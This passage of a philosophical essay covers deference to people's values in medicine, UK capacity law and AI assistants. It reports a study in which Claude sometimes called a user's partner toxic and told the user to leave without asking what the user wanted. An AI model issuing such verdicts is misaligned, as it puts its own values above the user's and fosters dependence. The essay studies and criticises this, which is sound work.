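Older people are somewhat more willing to let the doctor decide, but most still want a say. In Ihrig and colleagues' sample, 48% of men aged 50 or under wanted to decide themselves, compared with 29% of men over 70. Only 7% of the men over 70 wanted to leave the decision to the doctor. In a survey of older Swiss adults, *Assessing the predictive power of psychological empowerment and health literacy*, 86.5% wanted at least a share in decisions about their care. The age difference may partly be generational, since *a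 meta analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour*, which covers 33 studies, found that patients had come to want a more active role over the previous decade.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Ihrig and colleagues list studies in which the share of patients who wanted the doctor to decide was 11% in Japan, 19% in the Netherlands and over 30% in Spain. But their table gives two figures for Germany, 6% and 24%, most likely because the patients were recruited differently. Most of the prostate patients were using an online decision aid or belonged to a support group, and people who look for information probably want to use it. In Canada, 58% of the prostate patients in one small study wanted the doctor to decide, but only 8% did in another study a few years later. The figures vary almost as much within countries as between them, so they give a doctor little reason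 to go by a patient's nationality.

*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients more often said they wanted a passive role when researchers asked about decisions in general than when they asked about a particular treatment. They also said so more often when asked afterwards. On average, 60% of patients had the role they wanted. The rest mostly wanted more say than they had, so doctors who misjudge what patients want more often involve them too little than too much.

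Patients may also want their relatives to take part in decisions. In *Preferred and actual involvement of caregivers in oncologic treatment decision-making*, a review of 22 studies, a median of 75% of cancer patients wanted a caregiver involved. The share was lower in Western countries than in Asian ones. Patients said the caregiver's most important role was to listen and give emotional support, which is a smaller role than deciding for them.

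### Asking an AI assistant for a verdict

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when they receive help, rather than what they say in surveys that they want from a helper. It used 1.5 million conversations, held over eight days in December 2025, between members of the public and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

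Among other things, the researchers looked for users who let Claude make value judgments for them. They rated a conversation as moderate if the user did this regularly, for example by asking Claude whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user did it systematically and said something like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations were severe. The researchers then analysed the moderate and severe cases together, a total of 7,883, or about one in 190 conversations in the whole sample.

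Rates were much higher when people talked about their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk that the user was handing over value judgments, handing over actions, or coming to believe something false. This was true of below 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Nearly all the users who left value judgments to Claude asked for them directly, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they seldom disputed the answer. Most often they wanted Claude to judge someone in their lives. In some conversations Claude called a partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.

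To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when they had handed over value judgments to at least a moderate degree. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had actually judged or acted against their own values.

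Neither result shows whether the guidance was good for them. The signs in the unhappy conversations were often expressions of regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated one in which Claude asked what she cared about. Some people who sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted later wrote "it wasn't me". They may have been right, but many had just been rejected or blocked, and people in that position often regret messages they wrote themselves.

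Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers in support. In a further test with invented conversations, they marked the assistant down for directly answering someone who had handed over a value judgment, but not for sending her back to her own values. This standard deserves some scrutiny, because an assistant does well under it by withholding what the user asked for. The researchers acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer.

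### When someone wants to be guided

Suppose the father gets tired of the subject and tells his daughter to decide. She is supposed to start from his values, but if one of those values is to be guided by his family, it seems she can follow his values only by putting them aside and using her own.

But "you decide" can mean several things. The father may want his daughter to find out which flats are warm and which are damp, which doesn't displace his values. Or he may want her to choose for him, as he might ask a friend to buy him a coat, expecting the friend to go by his taste rather than the friend's own. He might even want her to tell him what he ought to care about.

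The Control Preferences Scale measures who patients want to make the final choice, but not whose values they want the choice to follow. A patient who leaves everything to his surgeon may assume she will choose with his life in mind. So the patients in Jordan who wanted someone else to decide were not asking to live by their doctors' values. If anything, their doctors had more reason to ask what mattered to them, because helpers who choose for other people tend to bring in their own ideals, and a patient who has handed over the decision is less likely to notice.

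The argument from respect allows people to hand over decisions. If a decision belongs to the father, he can pass it to his daughter and later take it back, as Feinberg's emphasis on consent and Groll's on authorisation both suggest. If she insisted that he compare the flats himself because independence is good for him, she would be imposing her own ideal on him. Being left to decide for oneself can be unwelcome. *Why do patients decline surgical trials?* reports interviews in which some older, well-educated patients with bladder cancer were frustrated that their consultants gave them so little direction.

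Some researchers would press patients to take part anyway. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer patients, decision-making roles and care quality ratings* describes a study in which patients whose doctors had controlled the decision were less likely to rate their care as excellent. The researchers recommended shared decisions for everyone, including patients who say they want a less active role. A similar report, *most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, mentions a weakness in this kind of evidence. The questions about doctors' communication covered things that are likely to be missing when a doctor decides alone, so doctors who shared decisions were bound to score better. Patients may also be worse off in other ways when doctors take over. The finding is a good reason to offer reluctant patients a share in the decision, but not to make them take it.

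The helper has to find out whether the wish for guidance is a value or only a preference. A monk who has obeyed his abbot for thirty years plans his life around obedience and judges himself by it, whereas a man who has just heard he has cancer may only want the conversation to end. *Patients' preferences regarding shared decision-making in prosthodontic treatment* cites a study of people with gum disease who wanted less autonomy after their diagnosis than at their first visit. Information can have the opposite effect. In the Cochrane review, patients who had used a decision aid were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Some people who say "you decide" probably mean that they don't understand the options well enough, so the doctor should explain the options and ask again before she accepts.

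Giving someone the values themselves is harder. The daughter can tell her father that his grandchildren ought to matter more to him than his garden, but even if he agrees, he has only accepted her advice. Being a good grandfather becomes his value when he plans around it and minds missing a birthday.

Some people have settled on a guide for their values. A woman who follows her rabbi's rulings has chosen a tradition and a person to interpret it, and she knows enough about both to notice a ruling that seems out of character. A friend who answers her questions from within that tradition is deferring to her. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is a narcissist probably hasn't chosen a guide this way. She may not know what the answer assumes about loyalty or forgiveness, so she can't tell whether she would accept those assumptions.

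Refusing to answer her would be a poor way to respect her, since she asked for help. A better reply would give an opinion and say which values it depends on, for example that she should leave if honesty matters more to her than keeping the household together. She may find this less satisfying than a plain verdict and be less likely to give it a thumbs up. But she can check it against what she cares about, and it is still useful if she turns out to care more about the household. For small matters, such as which of two polite messages to send, a plain answer will usually do.

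The daughter can do much the same. If her father tells her to choose the flat, she can choose it without asking him to study the floor plans again. She should look for one with its own front door, because he has told her how much that matters to him, and let him see it before she signs anything.

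## Laws, court cases and written rules for helpers

If the father had a stroke and could no longer follow a conversation about flats, somebody would have to choose for him. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the rules for that choice, which apply to a daughter as well as a surgeon. They begin with a presumption that adults can decide for themselves.

### The test of capacity

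Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under the Act, everyone must assume that a person has it until someone shows that he probably doesn't. If the daughter thinks her father lacks the capacity to choose where he lives, she has the burden of proving it.

Mr Justice Peter Jackson summarises the test for capacity in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015). A person lacks capacity on a matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to decide it at the time. To decide, they must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate their decision. Before treating someone as unable to decide, helpers must take all practicable steps to help them do so. The daughter might wait for the morning, when her father is most alert, find his hearing aids, and show him photographs of the flat instead of a floor plan. She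 can't conclude that he lacks capacity merely from his age or appearance.

Because the test concerns one decision at one time, a person can pass it on some matters and fail it on others. The father might be unable to weigh the sale of his house but able to say who should visit him. He might fail in March, when he has an infection, and pass in April.

The Act also forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because he makes an unwise decision. The word "merely" still allows an unwise decision to raise doubts. If the father sent his savings to a man who phoned him, his daughter could reasonably ask whether he had understood what he was doing. But she would have to find out how he reached the decision before concluding that he was unable to make it.

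A finding of incapacity is therefore an undercutting defeater, since it doesn't show that the person's choice is wrong. This is hardest to remember when assessing whether someone can "use and weigh" information. The father gives the risk of a fall much less weight than his daughter does. A doctor who shared her priorities might record that the father can't weigh the risk, when he has weighed it and cares more about something else.

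A patient who passes the test makes the decision himself. Jackson describes an adult's right to refuse medical treatment as absolute. The patient doesn't have to justify his refusal to anyone, and a doctor who operates without consent commits a criminal assault. Such a refusal has the same authority in law that Groll gives to Bob's refusal.

### The patient's point of view

Under the Act, whoever decides for a person without capacity must act in his best interests. To judge what these are, she must consider his past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence him if he could decide, rather than rely only on her own standards. She must also encourage him to take part in the decision as fully as he can.

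The main question in the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) was how to apply this. Mr James went into hospital in May 2012, caught an infection and ended up on a ventilator. After a stroke and further infections he lacked capacity, though he seemed to recognise his family and friends and to enjoy their visits. The hospital asked for a court declaration that doctors could withhold painful or very physical treatments, such as trying to restart his heart, if he got worse. His family believed that he still took pleasure in his life and would want it to continue.

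The trial judge refused the hospital's request, but the Court of Appeal sided with the hospital. It held that a treatment was futile unless it would improve the patient's general health enough to avert the prospect of death, and that his wishes should be judged by what a reasonable patient would think, a generalisation of the kind Mill distrusted. The Supreme Court rejected both ideas. It held that a treatment isn't futile if it lets a patient resume a life he would regard as worthwhile, and that the wishes that count are his own, so far as anyone can discover them.

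Even so, the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result. By the time the Court of Appeal ruled, Mr James had deteriorated so far that he had very little chance of regaining even the limited life he had been enjoying, and he died ten days later. A treatment doesn't work just because a patient values it, and neither the patient nor a court acting for him can order doctors to provide it.

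Judges also start from a strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's best interests. In Mr James's case, that presumption and his family's account of his wishes both favoured treatment. The *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), by the London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, discusses a more recent case, *The Hillingdon Hospitals v YD*, under the heading "Refusal of Withdrawal of Treatment". The report treats the case as an example of how the law's intense focus on what the patient cares about can support continuing treatment when the patient's values favour it, although people often associate that focus with letting patients die.

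### Mr B's refusal

In *Wye Valley*, the presumption in favour of life conflicted with the patient's wishes. Mr B, a 73-year-old with a badly infected foot, refused amputation. Without it, a surgeon expected him to die within days, or a week or two at most. If doctors amputated, he might live for a few years, though the only estimate was one doctor's "very approximate guess" of about three.

Mr B had lived with serious mental illness since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, which told him whether to take his medicine. He thought his leg would get better with proper care if people let him use it, and he cut off discussion of the alternatives. Jackson found that Mr B couldn't weigh the medical evidence and so lacked capacity to decide about his foot.

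The hospital trust argued that Mr B's wishes and religious beliefs deserved very little weight because they were so closely connected with the illness that had taken away his capacity. The Official Solicitor, who represented him, disagreed about the weight but still supported the amputation, on a very fine balance. So did an independent psychiatrist, who said he didn't really know where the balance fell but felt more comfortable morally on the side of preserving life. Yet the trust and the Official Solicitor both accepted that someone with full capacity could quite reasonably refuse the amputation Mr B didn't want.

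Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked with him for over an hour. He counted the years of life that Mr B would otherwise lose as a reason to operate. Mr B had managed a stable life before he went into hospital, with some pleasures such as browsing in charity shops and collecting books and clocks, and he might adapt to losing a foot. The surgeon had known similar patients come to terms with it.

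On the other side, Mr B had opposed amputation for about a year, in the strongest terms. Doctors would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance, keep him sedated for some time afterwards, and then somehow get him to cooperate with rehabilitation. The missing foot would continually remind him that they had ignored his wishes, and he would believe that they had acted against God's. Surgeons might find during the operation that they had to remove the whole leg. He could never live on his own again, and would most likely go to a nursing home, which he dreaded because his partner had died in one. He might spend much of the time the operation gained him recovering from it.

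Jackson refused to authorise the operation over Mr B's opposition, writing that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them". Surgeons could still perform it if Mr B changed his mind in time.

Mr B was plainly wrong to think his leg would heal, and nobody helping him had reason to defer to him about that. But his refusal didn't depend on the mistake. He told the judge that he wasn't afraid of dying and didn't want the operation even if he was going to die. If he had said only that the leg would heal, his wishes would have been much weaker evidence of what he valued.

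The trust's argument about illness is harder to answer, because illness can distort what people want. Jackson accepts that delusions may sometimes justify giving a person's wishes less weight, but he denies that they do so automatically. Mr B's faith had been part of him for so long that Jackson compared imagining him without it to imagining an unmusical Mozart. Helpers often ask what someone valued before he fell ill, as the intern did with Mr. R., the paralysed rider. For Mr B, that would have meant asking what he valued in his early twenties, fifty years earlier, when he was a different person.

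But Jackson weighed everything that bore on Mr B's good, as Groll's surrogate does for Carl, rather than treating the refusal as an order. The refusal affected nearly everything he weighed. He held that there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little such a person's wishes may count.

### A presumption in writing

That same year the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, had proposed a firmer rule. Decision-makers would assume that the wishes of a person without capacity determine what is in his best interests, unless they had good reason not to. This is close to the presumption of deference, extended to people who can no longer decide for themselves.

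Jackson thought this was a bad idea, even though he had just followed such a person's wishes when the man was likely to die as a result. He wrote that it would only start arguments about what counts as a good reason, and would not have helped in Mr B's case. He is probably right that it wouldn't make the law more certain, because the trust could have offered its argument about illness as its good reason.

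But a presumption also settles what to do when the reasons are evenly balanced. The psychiatrist and the Official Solicitor both found the case extremely close, and the importance of preserving life was part of why they favoured surgery. If the law had required them to start from Mr B's wishes, they might well have supported his refusal.

Victoria, in Australia, has a rule of roughly this kind. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, quotes the state's 2019 guardianship law, under which a surrogate must give all practicable and appropriate effect to a person's will and preferences unless this would cause the person serious harm. With such an exception, the presumption can no longer apply in some of the most disputed cases. Death from an infected foot looks like serious harm, so a Victorian surrogate might have had less reason to follow Mr B's wishes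 than Jackson had.

### Article 12

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further than either of these laws, at least as its own committee reads it. Article 12 recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In a General Comment of 2014, the committee that monitors the convention held that Article 12 prohibits surrogates from deciding for people and requires others to support them in deciding. It held that people don't lose the right to make their own decisions even in extremely limited circumstances, though Barclay thinks the text might seem to allow this. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, the committee requires the people around him to act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences instead of his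 best interests.

Support may mean explaining complicated information, going through the risks of each option, or helping someone put a decision into words. The Act already requires such help before anyone can conclude that a person lacks capacity. The Act and the General Comment differ on what should happen when that help doesn't work. Suppose that after his stroke the father keeps asking to go home, and everything his daughter knows about him suggests he means it, but he would almost certainly fall on the stairs within a week. Under the Act, she has to weigh the fall against his wishes, whereas under the General Comment the fall matters only so far as it bears on what he wants.

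Much in the history of guardianship supports the committee's reading. Barclay accepts that guardians have often taken over decisions that people could have made with proper support, and have sometimes used their power for their own benefit. Even honest surrogates let their own values cloud their judgment, and people who never get to make decisions have little chance to become good at it. Many disability scholars add that incapacity largely results from how society treats people, so with enough support nearly everyone could make their own decisions.

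### What happened to Rose

Barclay thinks this oversimplifies respect. She describes a fifty-year-old woman she knew with a severe cognitive disability, whom she calls Rose. Rose's legs were swollen and very painful, and doctors diagnosed lymphoma, a blood cancer. She was terrified of doctors and refused treatment. More than once, people close to her explained the illness, the treatment and what would happen without it. Rose told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she went out, and that she just wanted the shooting to stop. Her carers concluded that they had given her extensive support and now had to respect her decision, and she died of the lymphoma.

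In Groll's terms, the carers treated Rose's will as structurally decisive, so they set her well-being aside. Barclay doubts that this respected her. People with cognitive disabilities have suffered from medical neglect as well as from controlling guardians. Given this history, she argues, leaving Rose's interests out of the decision can express the attitude that her life matters less. The carers may not have had this attitude, but Barclay holds that an action can have a public meaning that the person doing it doesn't intend.

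She does not conclude that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. A surrogate might have decided that the terror and distress would be intolerable and let her refuse. Rose would still have died, but somebody would have considered what she stood to lose.

An advocate of Article 12 could dispute the claim about what the carers' conduct expressed by replying that taking the decision away from Rose would express something worse. Barclay doesn't really need this claim. Rose's fear of doctors was real, and a helper should have given it full weight. But nobody could tell from her belief about the shooting whether she would rather die than have treatment. Jackson had both kinds of evidence about Mr B and could use one without relying on the other. A surrogate for Rose could have done the same, and would have had reason to keep looking for help she could bear, such as pain relief at home.

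The General Comment is also difficult to apply to people who have never used language. Attentive carers can often tell which food, music and company such a person likes, and Barclay thinks they should usually go by that. Deciding about a feeding tube is different. A mother may insist that her son, who regularly chokes, would refuse one because he loves eating. Barclay answers that she herself loves food too, but would almost certainly think again if she needed a tube.

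Some philosophers have proposed that a trustee could do such a person's reasoning for him, much as an artificial leg replaces a missing one. Barclay objects that a runner chooses to put on her artificial leg, whereas the son has no clear way to authorise his trustee. She compares the trustee to Ken, a man who tells everyone what his partner thinks. Ken insults his partner by assuming that her mind is simple enough for him to know it so well.

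The father has left eighty years of evidence of what he cares about, so the best interpretation of his will might serve him well, though relatives often predict treatment choices wrongly. If a person has never formed a view on the matter, a helper who must interpret his will is likely to attribute her own values to him. It would be more honest for her to admit that she is making the decision, and to give his likes and fears as much weight as she can.

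### Contentment as consent

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave new legal force to the feelings of people who lack mental capacity. The case concerned article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars depriving anyone of liberty without a proper legal procedure and access to a court. Article 5 applies to some care homes as well as prisons.

In *Cheshire West* (2014), the court had held that people without capacity were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It made no difference whether they liked the place. Souresh and Cairns (2026), in *A new era for detention in care*, quote Lady Hale's explanation that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Referrals for official authorisation rose from 13,700 in the year before the judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24.

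Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). They held that someone who lacks capacity to choose where to live may still give "valid consent" to living there. He needs only enough basic awareness of his living arrangements to know and communicate whether he is happy with them. An objection will usually count towards a finding that he is deprived of his liberty. Such a finding brings back the legal safeguards but doesn't entitle him to leave.

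*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) sets out the limits on inferring consent. Nobody should infer it where there is serious doubt about the person's attitude, and compliance may count for less if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress their objections. The court still found that a young woman known as MEG consented, although she had outbursts, took tranquillisers and sometimes had to be physically restrained. She seemed happy in her home and showed no wish to leave, and the court didn't think the medicine had stopped her forming a view.

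The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland welcomed the judgment, having argued that decisions about a placement should take into account any feelings the adult can express about it. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities were alarmed. The new approach applied immediately, and judges have begun to work out what it means for individuals. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) discusses an example from October, *TW v Worcestershire County Council*.

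Both reactions make sense. It was odd for the law to treat MEG's happiness as irrelevant to whether she was deprived of her liberty. But relying on her happiness would remove a safeguard, because authorisation brings in independent people to check the arrangements. A resident may be content because he has never seen anything better, and such a resident is unlikely to ask for a review.

A person can also be content while living against their own values. Suppose the father, after his stroke, settled into a locked care home and seemed cheerful there. His cheerfulness could now count as consent to the locked door, even though he had always valued independence. The home would still have to be in his best interests, and under the Act his daughter could cite his past wishes and lifelong values as well as his present mood. But without routine authorisation, she might have to raise the matter herself.

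### Rules for AI assistants

Companies that make AI assistants have also written rules about deference. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms as a very strong default, while also caring about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only them, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy.

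The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar rule for the company's models. If a conversation seems to go against the user's own long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out, and then respect the user's decision once he understands the concern.

Both companies limit deference when there is a risk of serious harm to other people or when the user's own life is at risk. When a user's life is at risk, Anthropic wants Claude to refer them to emergency services, even if the business using Claude has told it to stick to other subjects. OpenAI forbids its assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. These are the companies' intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

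Neither set of rules gives the assistant powers like a court's over the user. Mostly it can only help, warn or decline, and Kant left helpers free to decline. If the father asked how to clear his gutters from a ladder, both companies' rules would favour warning him of the danger and then telling him how. But if he had become confused since the stroke, his daughter could see him trying to put up the ladder indoors, while the assistant might have only his typing to go on.

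## How strong the presumption is and what defeats it

When a man puts up a ladder indoors, his daughter has a clear reason to stop deferring to what he says. Most reasons are less clear, and whether they defeat the presumption depends partly on how strong it is. The father before his stroke is a harder case, because he is of sound mind but may be making a mistake.

### A tie-breaker, a weight or a bar

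At its weakest, the presumption would be a tie-breaker. The daughter would weigh everything that affects her father's good, and his values would decide the matter only if the house and the flat came out equal. That might have helped in a case as close as Mr B's, but exact ties are rare, and a helper who was even slightly surer of her own opinion would never have to defer.

A stronger presumption counts against interference in its own right. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) holds that paternalism is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can justify it, and that some kinds of interference need a larger benefit than others. In his example, a recovered alcoholic could deceive her grown-up son in three ways to keep him from drinking. She might hide the appeal of alcohol from him by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements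 and keeping him away from friends who drink. She might let him think about drinking but exaggerate the dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she might conceal that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him out.

Cholbi thinks that hiding the phone call is the least objectionable of these, because the mother accepts her son's decision and doubts only that he will keep to it. When she exaggerates the dangers, she interferes with the decision itself. When she hides alcohol from him, she determines what he can make decisions about. A benefit large enough to justify hiding the call might therefore not justify exaggerating the dangers, and a conscientious paternalist will choose the least objectionable interference that works.

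Cholbi states two limits to this ranking. It compares only ways of interfering with the same aim, so keeping someone from the church of his choice may be worse than misleading him about a brand of pasta. It also ranks acts only by how wrong they are as paternalism, and tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert is generally worse overall than telling her the dessert isn't very nice. Still, the ranking suits a presumption about values, since a helper who wants to change what someone cares about needs a better reason than one who helps him stick to it.

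The strongest form of the presumption rules out weighing a person's choice against the benefits of overriding it. Groll argues that a competent patient's refusal of surgery is structurally decisive, so the doctor may not weigh it against the good the surgery would do.

The strength of the presumption can vary with the decision the daughter faces. If she wants to move her father against his will, the bar is the right model, for the reasons that Groll and Feinberg give. If she is deciding which help to offer on a free Saturday, she isn't overriding anybody, so his values can count as a weight. The tie-breaker is too weak even for this choice, because her father's opinion about his own good is evidence, which counts even when the other considerations aren't evenly balanced.

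### A calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much that evidence is worth. Suppose that either the house or the flat is better for the father, and that on questions like this he is right 80% of the time and his daughter 70%. Both figures are invented. (The 68% accuracy of surrogates is no substitute, because it measures how well relatives predict a patient's answers, not how well they judge his good.)

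If the two of them make their mistakes independently, he is right and she is wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of cases. She is right and he is wrong in 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and he is right in 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, of those. In general, with *p* for his reliability and *q* for hers:

chance that he is right when they disagree = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

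This comes to more than half whenever he is more reliable than she is.

Suppose she learns that a new medicine has been clouding his thinking. His reliability was 0.8, which is 0.3 better than a coin flip. If the medicine halves that advantage, his reliability falls to 0.65 and his chance of being right when they disagree falls to 44%. If the medicine removes the advantage, his reliability falls to 0.5 and her chance of being right when they disagree is 70%, which equals her own reliability because his opinion no longer carries any information.

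What she should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose moving him when the house was better does 10 units of harm. Leaving him there when the flat was better might do equal harm, or twice as much if he fell. Suppose also that overriding him adds 5 for the wrong done to him. Any misery he feels after the move is already counted in the 10. The table gives the expected harm of each choice, which is the harm of the mistake multiplied by its probability, plus 5 if she overrides him.

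| His reliability | Chance he is right when they disagree | Go by him, equal stakes | Go by him, staying wrongly is twice as bad | Override him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 63% | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.65 | 44% | 5.6 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 | 30% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

When the stakes are equal, going by his judgment does less harm in every row. Because of the 5 points, this holds even when he judges no better than chance. When staying wrongly is twice as bad as moving wrongly, she should still go by his judgment at his normal reliability, but not if his advantage is halved. At his normal reliability, overriding him does less harm only once staying wrongly is about three times as bad.

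The calculation assumes that nothing else favours the house or the flat. If father and daughter tend to make the same mistakes, his chance of being right when they disagree is somewhat higher than 63%, because the mistakes they share never appear as disagreements. The 5 points also give respect a finite weight, so a large enough harm will always outweigh it. Groll denies this, and the table is no evidence against him because it is built on the assumption that he is wrong. A daughter who accepts his view can still use the first two columns to decide what to offer her father and how hard to argue.

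### Two kinds of defeater

The medicine is an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be evidence about the flat itself. Suppose the father spends a month in a rented flat, sleeps well, sees more of his friends, and still insists that the house is better for him. If such a month is three times as likely when the flat is better for him as when the house is, the odds that he is right fall from 12:7 to 12:21. That gives him a 36% chance of being right, although his judgment is as reliable as before.

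Undercutting evidence, which casts doubt on a person's judgment, often gives a helper less reason to substitute her own than she expects, because it doesn't make her judgment any better. Suppose a medicine has left a woman's father guessing at what suits him, and she has never been good at telling either. Her opinion is then no more likely to be right than his, and she would do better to find out what he said before he started taking the medicine than to rely on her own view.

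Evidence often rebuts the presumption about a person's means, but rarely about his values. A month in a flat can show that a man was wrong about how he would sleep there. Showing directly that he is wrong to prize independence requires a standard for judging that value. Tiberius would use the man's other values, and an objectivist would use a list of goods, so the strength of her evidence would depend on how good the list is.

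Cholbi thinks respect sets a high bar for evidence that a person's judgment is faulty, and even obliges helpers to disregard some of the evidence they have, much as a judge must disregard hearsay. He considers the objection that if someone plainly chooses badly, it would be make-believe to treat him as though he chose well. He replies that anyone who can reason can also reason badly, so respecting a person's power to reason has to include respecting some poor uses of it.

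The comparison also answers the objection that the presumption is make-believe. A judge who excludes a confession may privately think the man did it, but must keep that belief out of the verdict. The daughter can likewise go on believing that her father is hopeless with money, as long as she doesn't count every bad purchase towards a case for taking over his bank account.

### Missing information and impaired judgment

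In *Against Autonomy*, Conly imagines someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would grab his arm. Deference to his values doesn't rule this out, because he presumably wants to quench his thirst and stay alive, and is wrong only about what is in the bottle.

Missing information is usually the easiest defeater to remove, because the helper can supply it. Once the person knows, the presumption applies again. But it can be hard to say when he knows enough. Conly points out that many motorcyclists who ride without helmets are well aware that they risk worse injuries. Defenders of helmet laws answer that these riders don't really appreciate the danger, because they haven't vividly imagined life after a crash. Conly doubts that anyone has a neutral account of what it means to be informed.

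A helper can at least avoid using "appreciate" to mean "agree with me" by choosing the test before she hears the answer. The daughter might decide that her father knows enough about falls if he can say roughly how likely a bad fall is and has talked to a neighbour who broke her hip. If he does both and still wants to stay, she can't claim that anyone who truly appreciated the danger would leave.

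More information won't fix impaired judgment, but waiting sometimes will. The legal test of capacity determines when an adult loses the final say, but people who would pass it can still judge badly, for instance when they are exhausted, drunk or newly bereaved. If the decision can wait, a helper has good reason to ask for a delay. If it can't, she should consider which of the person's judgments the impairment affects, as the judge did with Mr B.

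When someone has largely lost their powers of reasoning, Cholbi thinks the helper's task changes from respecting those powers to protecting or restoring them. The helper still needs a justification for what she does. Cholbi admits that it is often hard to tell whether a heavy drinker, say, is reasoning badly or hardly reasoning at all. So far as the drinker still has these powers, Cholbi would rank interferences in the same order as before. Keeping a man who wants to stop drinking out of the pub is easier to justify than deceiving him about what alcohol does.

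### Conflicting values

Bill Glod, a libertarian critic of paternalism, gives a fair account of his opponents' case, which includes the example of a heavy smoker who badly wants to live to see his grandchildren. They say that forcing him to quit may serve the value he ranks higher.

They need to know that he does rank it higher, and they can't learn that from the conflict. A person who wants two things and can't have both isn't necessarily confused. A Jehovah's Witness may want to obey God even if it means dying, and also long to see her daughter graduate. A doctor who gave her blood because of the second wish would be settling the conflict for her. If she told him that each of these mattered to her more than anything else, she would have contradicted herself, and he should ask her which she meant.

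Conflict among someone's values is therefore a weaker reason to set aside the presumption than it seems. The helper can raise the conflict with the person and can sometimes reduce it. For example, if the father wants to stay but fears being a burden, the helper can find him a paid cleaner. A helper has grounds to act on one of the person's values against another only when the person's own ranking is clear and what they are doing goes against it.

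Tiberius gives an example that comes close, a friend who stays with an abusive partner at great risk to herself and her children. If the friend does value the relationship, Tiberius thinks the friend almost certainly needs to change that value, because it threatens other things that she values more, or would have to value more for her life to go well. The claim about what she would have to value is bolder, because a helper can ask the friend what she values more, but needs a theory of well-being to know what she should value more. The danger to the children is a reason to act regardless of their mother's values.

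### A sudden break with the past

The intern who wanted to refuse Mr. R., the paralysed rider, was right that his request to die was out of character. But people act out of character for good reasons as well as bad ones. The request was evidence that he had changed, and everyone on the ward knew the accident was the cause. They didn't know whether it had distorted his judgment or taught him something about what he could bear.

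If shock explains Mr. R.'s request, the shock is an undercutting defeater, and its force should weaken as the shock fades. The intern is committed to predicting that he would return to his old values if he had time to think. She therefore has a reason not to make thinking harder for him, such as by sedating him or hiding the prognosis. If he keeps making the request for weeks, her prediction has failed. She could still insist that his real self is buried, but then nothing he did could count as evidence against her theory.

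It helps to imagine the break going the other way. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood all her life and suddenly accepts it has departed from her values as sharply as Mr. R. did from his. A doctor who questions Mr. R. for days but sends for the blood at once is probably checking whether patients agree with him, when he means to check their judgment. (The Witness's doctor may have less time, which is a fair reason to act sooner, but he should still ask.)

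### Values formed under oppression

People who can get very little sometimes seem to stop wanting more. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences, and many doubt that helpers should defer to them. Martha Nussbaum describes women in rural India who had put up with bad conditions. After a consciousness-raising programme, they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged their entrenched preferences by appealing to an idea of what people need to live well.

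A simpler explanation also fits the same events. The women may have wanted clean water all along and just not known that they could get it. If so, nobody had to correct their values. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but under either one, the helpers' best first step is to tell people what is possible and see what they ask for.

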